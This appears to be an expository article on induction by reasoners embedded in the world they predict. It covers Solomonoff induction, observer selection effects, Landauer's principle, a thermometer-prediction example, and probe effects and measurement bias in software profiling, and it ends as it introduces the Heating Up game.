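# Induction by reasoners that affect what they observe

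## Prediction from outside the world and from inside it

Measuring something can change it. When a driver presses a gauge onto a tyre valve, a little air escapes, so the gauge shows a slightly lower pressure than the tyre had before. This loss is usually too small to matter. Similarly, a cold thermometer takes heat from the water around it, and an ammeter alters the current in the circuit it measures.

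Induction is reasoning from the observed to the unobserved. Its standard theories, especially the mathematical ones, describe a predictor that receives observations and issues forecasts but has no other interaction with the world. Real reasoners are physical systems. They give off heat, take time, and disturb what they measure. Other people act on the forecasts they publish, and they collect evidence only in worlds where they exist. Each of these facts makes the data depend on the kind of system that gathers them. The problem is to determine how badly the standard theories fail when that dependence matters, and what should replace them.

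An *embedded reasoner* is a physical part of the world it reasons about. An *outside model* is a theory of induction in which the predictor is separate from the process it predicts and connected to it only through a few fixed channels. Researchers more often call such a model "Cartesian" or "dualistic", after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

### The outside model

In the simplest outside model, a predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. The history is the string of bits seen so far. A predictor is a rule that takes any history and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. When the next bit arrives, it is added to the history, and the predictor is applied again. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a recent account of this model. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter 2011) argues that learning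 a concept, sorting items into classes and fitting a curve can also be treated as predicting the next item in a sequence.

Predictors are usually scored by logarithmic loss, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose the sequence 1, 1, 0 arrives.

- A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.9 each time loses 0.15 + 0.15 + 3.32, or about 3.6 bits.
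- A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.5 each time loses 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits.

One confident wrong prediction can add more log loss than two confident correct predictions save. Over many rounds, a predictor minimizes its average log loss by announcing the true probability. If a bit comes up 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the best number to announce is 0.7.

Which predictor should someone use who knows nothing about the source of the bits? In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed using every computable pattern at once and trusting the short ones more. Take a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program. For a given history h, collect all the programs that make U print h (and then perhaps something more), and give each a weight of two to the minus its length:

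M(h) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with h

A program is minimal if cutting bits off its end would stop it from printing h. M(h) is also the probability that U prints h when each bit of its input is chosen by a coin toss, which is one way to see why short programs have the most weight. The forecast probability that bit a follows h is M(ha)/M(h). Suppose that, after some history, only three programs have non-negligible weight, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits. The 10-bit and 11-bit programs print a 1 next, and the 13-bit program prints a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1, so the forecast probability of a 1 is 12/13, or about 0.92.

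This scheme is called *Solomonoff induction*. The programs in the formula are deterministic, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that averaging over probabilistic processes gives the same M, up to a constant factor, when each process has a weight that halves for every extra bit in its description. This is why people call M a mixture.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth whenever the truth is computable. Let μ be the actual process, a computable rule that fixes the real probability of each next bit a after each history. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Then

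Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( M(a | h_t) − μ(a | h_t) )² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

where h_t is the history before round t, E is the average over the histories that μ produces, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. In words: square the gap between the forecast and the true probability, add up the squares over all rounds for ever, and the expected total is still finite. The gaps must therefore die away. If μ has a description of 100 bits, the total stays below about 69 plus the constant. Leaving the constant aside, the expected squared gap can exceed 0.01 in fewer than 7,000 rounds, however long the sequence runs.

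The theorem rests on one inequality. The mixture gives any history at least w times the probability that μ gives it, where w is the weight of μ in the mixture. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of μ by at most −log w. Sterkenburg proves this for any mixture, any predictor in it, and every sequence. If w is 2^(−K(μ)), the extra loss from not knowing μ at the start is at most K(μ) bits in total, however long the sequence. If w is zero, the bound is infinite, so the true process must have non-zero weight for the bound to be useful. The set of processes with non-zero weight is the *hypothesis class*, and the condition that it contains the true process is the *grain of truth* condition, or realizability.

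Rathmanner and Hutter think that condition requires very little, since the class includes every computable process and every physical system known to us seems computable. Sterkenburg is less convinced, because treating the class as universal means accepting that nature only ever produces computable sequences, a view he finds hard to evaluate.

Embedded reasoners raise a different concern, which would remain even if nature were fully computable. The probability μ(a | h) depends only on the next bit a and the history h, not on the predictor. If M were replaced with a coin, or with a faster machine that runs ten degrees hotter, μ would give the same probabilities. The theorem therefore implicitly assumes that the true process does not depend on what computes the prediction.

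Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, of which Sterkenburg gives a short version, gives some idea of how badly a predictor can do when this fails. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on it in every round. This proves that no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences. The proof doesn't apply to M, because M is not computable. The argument also describes a device that anyone could build, which reads each forecast and then outputs the bit that the predictor considered less likely.

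The inequality holds on every sequence, regardless of where the sequence came from, but it only compares the losses of two predictors on the same data. If a forecaster predicts a shortage of flour, people may hear the prediction and empty the shops. The forecaster then scores well on the resulting data, and a rival who would have predicted full shelves scores badly. Had people listened to the rival, the shelves might have stayed full. The forecaster's loss is in fact lower, but that is of little use in deciding which of them to employ.

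### What the next observation depends on

Write o for the next observation. The two pictures then differ as follows:

- outside model: P(o | h)
- embedded reasoner: P(o | h, c, f, e)

Here h is the history, c is the computation the reasoner carries out (including the measuring that supplies its data), f is the forecast it issues, and e is the fact that it exists to make the observation. The outside model keeps only h.

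The computation matters in two ways. The first is through *side effects of computation*, which are changes that running a computation causes in the world other than through its official output. For example, a processor warms the air around it, and a long calculation delivers its answer late. The second is through *measurement disturbance*, where taking a reading also alters the system under study, as with the tyre. The forecast matters when somebody reads it and acts on it. Existence matters in a rather different way, through selection.

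A richer outside model can account for part of this. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's set-up to an ideal agent called AIXI, which predicts with a version of Solomonoff induction and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, likens Solomonoff's predictor to something behind a wall with a small slit through which observations arrive. Hutter's set-up adds a second slit, through which actions leave. A published forecast or a decision to press a gauge onto a valve can go out through the second slit, and an agent of Hutter's type can learn that such actions have consequences. But the thinking that comes before the action passes through neither slit, and the model assumes that the agent exists.

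A model without c in it can also predict accurately for a long time. Suppose that an airtight tyre loses 0.01 bar each time its owner checks it, and that she checks it every morning and gets 2.40, 2.39 and 2.38. Anyone who has only the readings will infer a leak of 0.01 bar a day. If she checks again tomorrow, the forecast of 2.37 will be right, and the forecasts will stay right for as long as she keeps up the habit. If she instead travels for a hundred days, the leak hypothesis predicts about 1.4 bar on her return, but the gauge will show 2.37. More daily readings would not expose the mistake, because each one comes a day after the last, so the data cannot separate the effect of a day passing from the effect of a reading.

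### Influence and selection

In the tyre example, the reasoner's activity changes the world that the data describe. Selection changes only which parts of the world anyone gets to see. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) opens with the classic example, which comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond has any smaller ones. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence either way.

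Suppose one hypothesis is that every fish in the pond is longer than six inches, and another is that half of them are shorter. If the net took fish at random from a large stock, the probability of catching a hundred long ones in a row would be 1 on the first hypothesis and (1/2)^100, about 8 in 10^31, on the second, so such a catch would decisively favor the first. With the coarse net, the probability is 1 on both hypotheses, so the catch should not change the angler's odds between them.

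One can tell the two kinds of dependence apart by asking what would have been different had nobody looked. The tyre would hold more air, but the pond would hold the same fish, provided the angler puts them back alive. To correct for a causal influence, one adds it to the model of the process, which for the tyre means a loss of 0.01 bar per reading. Selection requires no change to that model, and one asks how probable the data are given that they could reach an observer.

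In the fishing case, the filter is a piece of equipment, and a finer net would remove it. Bostrom studies a filter that no equipment can remove, which is that somebody has to be there to have the data. He calls the resulting biases observation selection effects. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the web version of his opening chapter, distinguishes them from ordinary selection with a story from Francis Bacon about a temple that displayed pictures of sailors who had made vows and survived shipwreck. A visitor asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. This selection is ordinary because people ashore could have noticed that the drowned men were missing.

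Intelligent life on Earth is a harder case. Bostrom argues that it is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily on planets like ours, because every observer finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, or traces its origin to one, however rare such planets are. The hypotheses that intelligence evolves easily and that it evolves rarely give this observation the same probability, as long as both imply that intelligence arises somewhere. If we could poll every intelligent species in the universe, each would report that intelligence had evolved on its planet of origin, and we would learn nothing unless we could count the replies and compare them with the number of planets. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White hold instead that the fact to be explained is that life arose on *this* planet, which was more likely if life arises easily. So even in the basic case, philosophers disagree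 about what exactly the observer has observed.

Nobody in that dispute thinks that observers on distant planets exert a force on our planet. A critic once raised this point as an objection, and Bostrom answers that the probabilities are degrees of belief, not physical chances. Beliefs about remote observers can rationally affect beliefs about a coin on the table, even though those observers have no effect on how the coin falls.

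### Rules for counting observers

The reply about life on Earth works because someone exists under both hypotheses. It doesn't help when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. There are two competing rules for that case.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), a reasoner should reason as if it were a random member of the observers who actually exist in its *reference class*, the set of observers among whom it counts itself when applying the rule. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a reasoner should give each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in that world who are in the reasoner's situation.

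Bostrom argues for SSA with an example. A world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners adopt some other number, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. It makes no difference how they came to be in their cells. SSA is a rule for setting degrees of belief, and it doesn't imply that a physical lottery assigns identities.

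In the prison, the number of observers is fixed. SSA and SIA can disagree when the number varies, as in this simplified version of another of Bostrom's cases. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one person, in room 1. On heads, it creates two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. The rooms look the same from inside, and their numbers are on the outside of the doors. A woman wakes in one of the rooms, knows all of this, and wonders how the coin landed. The reference class is the people the machine creates.

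Under SSA, waking up gives her no evidence about the coin, because someone would have woken in either case, so her probability for heads is 1/2. Under SIA, the heads world gets double weight because it has two people in her situation, so her probability for heads is 2/3. She then opens the door and reads the number 1, which she was certain to find if the coin landed tails and had a one-half chance of finding if it landed heads. Under SSA, the weights are now 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for heads and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for tails, so her probability for heads falls to 1/3. Under SIA, they are 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for heads and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for tails, so her probability for heads falls to 1/2.

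| What she knows | Heads under SSA | Heads under SIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is in one of the rooms | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| She is in room 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The SSA column depends on the reference class. Suppose that 98 other people live outside the building and that she includes them in it. On heads, 2 people out of 100 are in rooms; on tails, 1 out of 99. Finding herself in a room is now almost twice as probable on heads as on tails, so SSA gives heads a probability of about 0.664 before she opens the door. SIA gives 2/3 with or without the neighbours. It is a weakness of SSA that its answer depends on whether she counts strangers who never doubted where they were, and the rule does not specify who belongs in the reference class.

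Another drawback of SSA is that it leads to the Doomsday argument. When the woman read the number 1, SSA raised the probability she gave to the world with fewer people. The same reasoning applies if birth order replaces room numbers and two theories of how long humanity will last replace the coin. Our fairly early place in the birth order then counts as evidence that fewer people will ever live. SIA starts by giving more weight to the theory with more people, and Bostrom proves that this exactly cancels the shift. He also remarks that the cancellation may be the most positive thing one can say for SIA.

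Bostrom's objections to SIA concern cases where no such cancellation occurs. If heads creates a million people instead of two, SIA makes the woman 99.9999% sure of heads before she has seen anything. Even if the coin is biased so that heads has a prior probability of one in a thousand, SIA makes her about 99.9% sure of heads. Bostrom then imagines physicists planning an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe that are otherwise equally good, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more probable. If one theory makes the universe finite and the other makes it infinite, SIA gives the infinite theory a probability of 1 without any experiment.

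Defenders of SIA accept these results but consider the Doomsday argument worse. Both SIA and SSA have consequences that most people find hard to believe. The two rules give identical answers, however, when every hypothesis under consideration implies the same number of observers in the reference class.

### The problem as posed for embedded reasoners

Researchers use the term *naturalized induction* for the general problem of how an agent can learn about a universe that contains it and computes it. In 2015 Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined what a formal statement of this problem would need. He does not offer a solution, but he shows that the three choices that define Solomonoff's problem become open questions when the agent is inside the world. The first choice is the set of possible environments. Solomonoff could include all computable ones, but almost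 none of those contain the agent in question, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. The second is how to score the agent. Solomonoff could use log loss, but an agent inside the world can build better sensors, or rearrange its surroundings until they are easy to predict, and it is unclear whether either should raise its score. The third is how to favour simple environments. Solomonoff could count the bits in a program, but measuring the simplicity of "possible realities" requires knowing what sort of thing a possible reality is.

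Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, extend the problem from prediction to action. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and controller and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. An agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and modify itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. Its size alone makes much of the theory of the outside model inapplicable, because an agent that cannot store a complete description of its world does not have the true world in its hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem's guarantee does not hold. Demski and Garrabrant treat reasoning about one's own existence as an observer as part of the same problem.

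More recent work in the theory of ideal agents starts from that diagnosis. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It also notes that researchers have usually assumed rather than proved that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a clean split between agent and environment as the normal assumption for a single learner, but argues that the assumption fails once the environment may contain other agents with the same design.

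## A program that measures or predicts the computer it runs on

A computer is a convenient first case because its side effects are easy to measure. A plug-in meter shows how much electricity a calculation uses, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat in the room. The calculation also takes time and occupies memory. When a program predicts or measures something that heat, delay or memory use can alter, running the program affects the data it collects.

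### Why computing gives off heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a partition divides a box in two, and the position of a single particle in the box stores one bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. To reset the bit to 0 without checking it, a machine can remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the particle has only the left half to move in. The particle keeps striking the piston, so pushing takes work, and if the temperature stays the same, all of that work leaves the box as heat. Even a very slow push releases kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K that is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules.

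Maroney and Timpson (2017), in *How is there a Physics of Information?*, give the general version:

ΔQ ≥ −kT ΔH

Here ΔQ is the heat given off and ΔH is the change in Shannon information, which measures the average uncertainty about the machine's state. The formula uses natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, for which the formula gives kT ln 2 of heat. A bit that equals 1 nine times out of ten has only 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so erasing it can release less than half as much heat.

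Only some steps of a computation erase information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output reveals its input. An AND gate gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 does not show which pair it was. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can avoid steps that erase information. It keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards until the record is blank again. No information is lost, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the energy used. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review, starts from two axioms: a reversible process requires no energy, and every bit that a machine irreversibly takes in or deletes requires some. The review also reports that Wojciech Zurek bounded the energy required for an individual calculation using Kolmogorov complexity, the same shortest-program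 length that appears as K(μ) in Solomonoff's theorem.

Bennett's method has practical drawbacks. The record takes up memory, and the machine has to run slowly to stay near the theoretical minimum. A reasoner that keeps receiving observations also needs a steady supply of blank memory, or it must erase something.

Physicists and philosophers still disagree about how widely Landauer's principle applies. Maroney and Timpson find remarkably little agreement about what a proof of it may assume. They think computation requires physical resources because physically embodied agents use physical systems to get answers. In one of their examples, an object just sits there while someone relabels its states so that they count as the outputs of a difficult calculation. The object then "computes" the result without using any resources. But whoever wants to read the result has to work out the labels, and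 doing that uses the resources the calculation requires.

Sources also disagree about which step of a measuring device's cycle must increase the entropy of its surroundings. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* identifies erasure as that step, while *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) identifies measurement. A reasoner that repeatedly takes readings and clears its memory performs both steps, so it increases entropy on either account.

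Real computers give off far more heat than Landauer's limit requires. For a rough estimate, assume a 120 W processor with ten billion transistors, a tenth of which switch on each of three billion clock ticks a second. That makes 3 × 10^18 switches a second at 4 × 10^(−17) joules each, or about 14,000 times kT ln 2. If each switch used only kT ln 2, the processor would draw about 9 milliwatts, so almost all of its heat comes from how engineers build computers rather than from Landauer's limit.

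*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) calls a fixed minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit overly simplistic, and proposes that designers minimize *entropy production*, which covers heat given off beyond the Landauer minimum. Suppose the particle in the box is in the right half nine times out of ten. The piston method still gives off 0.693 kT, although the minimum is 0.325 kT, so it wastes 0.368 kT. A predictor that gives this bit a probability of one half loses, on average, 0.368 nats more than one that uses the true figure of 0.9. Here the wasted heat, in units of kT, equals the extra log loss because removing the partition is the right procedure only if both halves are equally likely.

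*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) cites a result by Susanne Still and colleagues that a system gives off extra heat if it stores information about the past that does not help predict the future. But spending more energy does not necessarily improve the average forecast. *Universal thermokinetic decomposition of short-time information fluctuations* (2026) finds that over short times a system's average predictability does not depend on its thermodynamics, and that dissipation only makes the information more reliable from one run to the next.

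These results mostly concern systems that observe without acting. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and Smith (2025) study how much work a system can expect to extract when it also acts on its surroundings. A passive device that processes symbols on a tape must predict the next symbol to reach the energy limit. An agent that acts has to balance prediction against forgetting, so good prediction and energy efficiency may conflict.

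### A thermometer beside the processor

In this example, which uses invented figures, a program has to predict the readings of a thermometer next to its own processor. The room is at 22 °C, and each watt the processor draws adds 0.05 °C to the reading. The processor draws 20 W when idle and 120 W when working hard, so the thermometer shows 23 °C or 28 °C, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 °C.

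Suppose the program has only received readings from idle periods, and its model is a bell curve centred on 23 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Then somebody gives it a hard problem, and the thermometer climbs to 28 °C, which is ten standard deviations away. When two bell curves have the same width, the extra log loss from having the wrong centre is half the square of the error in standard deviations. Here that is 50 nats, or about 72 bits, per reading.

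If the program instead learns from equal numbers of idle and busy periods, it can fit a curve with two humps, one at 23 °C and one at 28 °C. This is a large improvement, but the program still gives half of its probability to the wrong hump because the curve doesn't account for whether its own processor is working hard. Each forecast therefore loses 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, more than it should.

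Giving the program the power draw as an input removes that loss too. The program can then fit a line, reading = a + b × watts, and the two sets of readings give a = 22 and b = 0.05. It can also forecast readings at power levels it has never seen, such as 25.5 °C at 70 W.

| Model | Extra loss per reading at 20 W | Extra loss per reading at 120 W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to idle readings | 0 | 50 nats |
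| Fitted to both, without power | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Fitted to both, with power | 0 | 0 |

The program still has to predict how much power it will be drawing at the next reading, including the power used to make the forecast. Suppose a careful forecast takes 30 seconds of heavy computation in every minute, and the thermometer responds to the average draw. The average is then 70 W, and the correct forecast is 25.5 °C. The program can calculate this beforehand because its draw depends on how long it computes, not on which number it outputs. If its running time varies with the data, it can keep the processor busy until a fixed deadline so that the draw is always the same. Heat from computation can also affect what an agent earns, as in a decision problem called the Heating Up game.

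### When the data reveal the program's own influence

Now suppose that the processor has drawn exactly 120 W since it was switched on. Every reading is close to 28 °C, and any line with a + 120b = 28 fits the data equally well. The room might be at 22 °C with the processor adding 0.05 °C per watt, or at 28 °C with the processor adding nothing. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every reading, so more readings won't change the odds between them. If the program prefers short hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, it will tend to favour the second, which needs no term for power. If the room is actually at 22 °C, the program's estimate of the room's temperature will then be six degrees too high, even though its forecasts of the readings are as good as they can be.

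When a lighter workload cuts the power to 20 W, the thermometer reads 23 °C, but the no-influence hypothesis still predicts 28 °C. How much the program loses depends on whether it kept the true hypothesis. Suppose it predicts with a mixture in which the true hypothesis started with a weight of 2^(−20). By the inequality behind Solomonoff's theorem, the mixture can lose at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, more than the true hypothesis over all the readings together. The first reading near 23 °C multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by e^50, about 5 × 10^21, which is enough to correct the mixture's predictions. A program that had kept only the no-influence hypothesis would lose 50 nats on every reading until someone refitted it.

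One change in workload may not show that the workload affects the thermometer if the program also considers the possibility that the room's temperature changed for another reason, such as somebody opening a window in the same hour. If the workload rises and falls many times and the thermometer reading follows, such coincidences become very improbable.

But a regular pattern can still mislead the program. Suppose it uses the processor heavily only in the afternoon, when sunshine warms the room by 2 °C. The thermometer reads 23 °C on idle mornings and 30 °C on busy afternoons, so the fitted line has a slope of 0.07 °C per watt instead of 0.05. The line predicts well as long as the timetable lasts, but it attributes the sun's warming to the processor. If the program uses the processor heavily one night, it forecasts 30 °C and the thermometer reads 28 °C. That error is four standard deviations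 and adds 8 nats to its log loss.

The standard remedy is to let a coin toss, rather than the timetable, decide each hour whether the processor works hard or idles. Sunny hours will then be divided about equally between busy and idle readings, and the average difference between the two will approach 5 °C. The program is experimenting on itself, so it must sometimes do pointless work and sometimes put off useful work. Smaller effects also take longer to detect. A change of 1 W moves the reading by 0.05 °C, a tenth of the random error. Even without any sun, the program would need about 800 readings at each power level before the difference was twice its standard error.

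The program can never take a reading with itself switched off. To get 22 °C for the room, it has to extend its line from 20 W down to 0 W and assume that the line stays straight. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines an agent's causal footprint as the difference between what happens in the actual run and what would have happened from the same starting conditions if the agent had been a passive object. This definition makes clear what the program is trying to estimate, but it doesn't supply the passive run, which nobody observes. The paper is speculative and goes on to offer accounts of gravity and consciousness, but the definition does not depend on them.

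### Timing a program from the same processor

Programmers have the same difficulty when they time software, because the timing code usually shares a processor with the program and disturbs it. They call this disturbance the *probe effect* or the observer effect. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) traces its formal study to 1992, when Malony, Reed and Wijshoff showed that recording a detailed trace of a program can make it run more than a thousand times slower.

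A slowdown of that size is easy to notice, but Todd Mytkowicz, Amer Diwan, Matthias Hauswirth and Peter Sweeney looked for problems caused by much smaller probes. Their first report, *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis* (2008), distinguishes two problems. The observer effect occurs when collecting data changes how the program behaves. Measurement bias occurs when the test conditions favour one of the two things being compared, and it would remain even if collecting the data changed nothing.

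To test for the observer effect, they ran nine standard test programs on a Pentium 4, which has built-in counters for events such as clock cycles. Reading these counters takes very few extra instructions. They first counted only cycles, then switched on more and more counters, with five runs at each setting. The cycle counts went up and down with no visible trend, although each added counter should have slowed the program slightly. Between the best and worst settings, the relative speed of a video encoder varied by 0.20 and that of a quantum-computer simulator by 0.12.

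They also inserted counters into the programs themselves, each of which adds an instruction. In an interpreter for the Perl language, this raised the number of executed instructions by less than 1.8%, but the interpreter ran between 15% faster and 8% slower depending on the choice of counters. Added instructions can speed a program up, probably because they shift the positions of code and data in memory, and a processor handles some positions faster than others. An analyst therefore cannot measure the overhead once and subtract it, because adding more counters does not reliably disturb the program more.

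The researchers had found that switching on counters changed the running time, and they then tested their explanation. They had been passing the list of counters to the measuring code through environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system places in memory ahead of the program's working data. A longer list moved that data to a different address. When they padded the text to the same length for every list and repeated the experiment on the video encoder, the variation almost disappeared. Almost all of it had come from the length of the text that named the counters, rather than from the counting. Like the fixed deadline in the thermometer program, padding keeps a side effect constant so that it cannot be mistaken for something else.

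The group's next paper, *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009), was about measurement bias. The researchers tested whether programs run faster when the compiler uses its O3 optimizations instead of the milder O2, a question many compiler researchers ask. They tested twelve programs on a Core 2 processor, repeated the tests for nine of them on a Pentium 4, and ran a selection on a simulated processor. They varied two details that should be irrelevant: the total size of the environment variables, and the order in which the linker, the tool that assembles a program from its parts, received those parts.

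- With 33 different link orders, the effect of O3 on the Perl interpreter ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup.
- With different environment sizes, the effect on a program called lbm ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup.

Repeated runs at any one setting agreed closely, so a researcher who repeated the test many times at a single setting would get a precise answer that might have the wrong sign. The bias also appeared on the simulator, where an analyst can read the cycle count without affecting the simulated program. This is good evidence that the two problems are separate.

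In their 2008 survey of conference papers, Mytkowicz and colleagues found 46 that reported data from real hardware. They found that 14 of these papers mentioned the overhead of their measuring tools, but found only one attempt to work out how the tools affected the results.

In 2010 the same four researchers studied profilers, which show programmers the methods (named pieces of code) on which a program spends its time. A sampling profiler interrupts the program many times a second and records which method is running. Four well-known profilers for the Java language often identified different methods as the most time-consuming, so at least some of them had to be wrong. One reason was that all four took samples only at *safepoints*, where the Java system can safely pause. Compilers remove many safepoints from busy stretches of code to save time, so the profilers under-report those stretches.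 This is a selection effect, like that of the coarse fishing net, because the samples come from only some parts of the program, even though it may be running just as it would unobserved. The profilers also influenced the programs they measured. Pendleton (2010), in *improving accuracy of java profilers*, quotes the study's finding that the Java system's optimizations interact with a profiler's sampling mechanism, which biases the profiles and makes the profilers disagree.

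Newer profilers are designed to depend less on safepoints. In *Don't Trust Your Profiler*, Burchell, Larose and colleagues (2023) tested six of them on 14 small programs, with 30 runs of 300 repetitions each. They chose programs that behave identically every time, to give the profilers the best possible chance. Average overhead was only 1% to 5.4%. Each profiler usually reported the same top method from run to run, but the top method and the top five still differed between profilers. Three of them, async-profiler, Honest Profiler and Java Flight Recorder, gave very similar results on all but two programs. Their agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that they are right, because they share some technical limitations.

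### Calibration, separate hardware and randomized set-ups

One can calibrate an instrument by measuring something whose true value is known. Marr (2025), in *can we know whether a profiler is accurate*, explains that this is hard for profilers because nobody knows the true distribution of running time in a modern Java program, and a simulation detailed enough to compute it would take too long. But a researcher can know the size of a change without knowing the starting point. In *Divining Profiler Accuracy* (2025), Humphrey Burchell and Stefan Marr slowed programs down by a set amount and checked whether four profilers registered the slowdown.

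One test slowed a whole program evenly, and all four profilers correctly kept giving each method the same share of the time. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a profiler that always attributes time to the wrong method would pass it too. A harder test slowed one chosen stretch of code. For a method called hasSome in one of the benchmark programs, async-profiler reported the correct increase and Java Flight Recorder came close. JProfiler assigned the increase to the method that calls hasSome, and YourKit showed no change. The two tests differ in the same way as a thermometer program with a constant workload and one that varies its workload on purpose.

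Developers can calibrate the overhead in a similar way. *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (2025) describes a monitoring tool whose developers have tracked its overhead since 2015 with a small test program. They separately measure the overhead of inserting the probes, taking the measurements, and writing out the results.

Such figures hold only for the conditions of the test. *uringscope* (2026) presents a monitor for io_uring, the Linux system through which programs submit requests to read and write data. When the storage device was the bottleneck, the monitor reduced throughput by between 0.7% and 9.9%, depending on the task, because the processor had idle time for the extra work. When the processor was the bottleneck, it reduced throughput by 31.9%. At 810,000 requests a second, each request takes about 1,235 nanoseconds, and monitoring adds 583. An engineer who calibrated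 this monitor on a slow disk and applied the result to a saturated processor would underestimate the slowdown, repeating the mistake made with the model fitted to idle readings.

The amount of probing matters just as much. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) compares tools that detect delays in how a computer handles network traffic. One general-purpose tool used about 1.5% of processor time when it probed only a few functions, and more than 25% when it probed every function that handles network packets. A specialized tool used about half as much processor time as the general-purpose one when probing the same few functions.

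Another approach is to move the measuring to separate hardware. The Pentium 4's built-in counters do this to a limited extent. Giving the collecting program its own processor core goes further. The program then doesn't compete directly for the first core's time, though it still uses power and may share memory with the program under study. In tests of the monitor *uringscope*, two tools that collected data on an additional core roughly doubled the total processor time. The mode of *uringscope* with less overhead runs inside the monitored task, and the total hardly changed. That mode still uses processor time, but the system counts it as the task's, so anyone who looks only at the total will mistake the monitor's work for the program's.

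A simulated processor removes the observer effect entirely. Of the 72 papers in the 2008 survey, 25 relied on simulation. But simulators can be inaccurate, and measurement bias still appears on them. For the thermometer, the equivalent would be a predictor in another building, which could compute as much as it needed to without warming the sensor. That solves the problem for that thermometer but doesn't help a program that has to predict the machine it runs on. In some physical models, such as worlds where the observers consist of classical particles, no calibration removes the disturbance from measuring.

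Randomized set-ups reduce measurement bias. To test whether O3 helps the Perl interpreter, Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes into 484 set-ups, and ran the O2 and O3 versions three times in each. The running time with O2 divided by the running time with O3 was 1.007, plus or minus 0.003. A ratio above 1 means that O3 took less time, so O3 makes the interpreter faster by a little under 1%, whereas single set-ups had suggested anything from a clear loss to a clear gain. The 2008 report gives the same figure but mistakenly calls it a slowdown, while the 2009 paper correctly describes it as a speedup.

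Using many different test programs is a weaker substitute for randomizing the set-up. Averaged over all twelve programs, the measured benefit of O3 still varied by 7% across 66 memory layouts. Randomizing the set-up doesn't remove the observer effect, because the probes are present in all 484 set-ups. It also averages out only the conditions that somebody thought of varying. One condition that the 2009 paper lists but did not vary is room temperature, which affects a processor's clock speed and rises during a long series of tests.

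## The Heating Up game: a choice that depends on how hard the agent thinks

A program that warms the thermometer it is trying to predict loses only some accuracy. It can lose more if something valuable depends on the thermometer, as in the Heating Up game that Soares describes.

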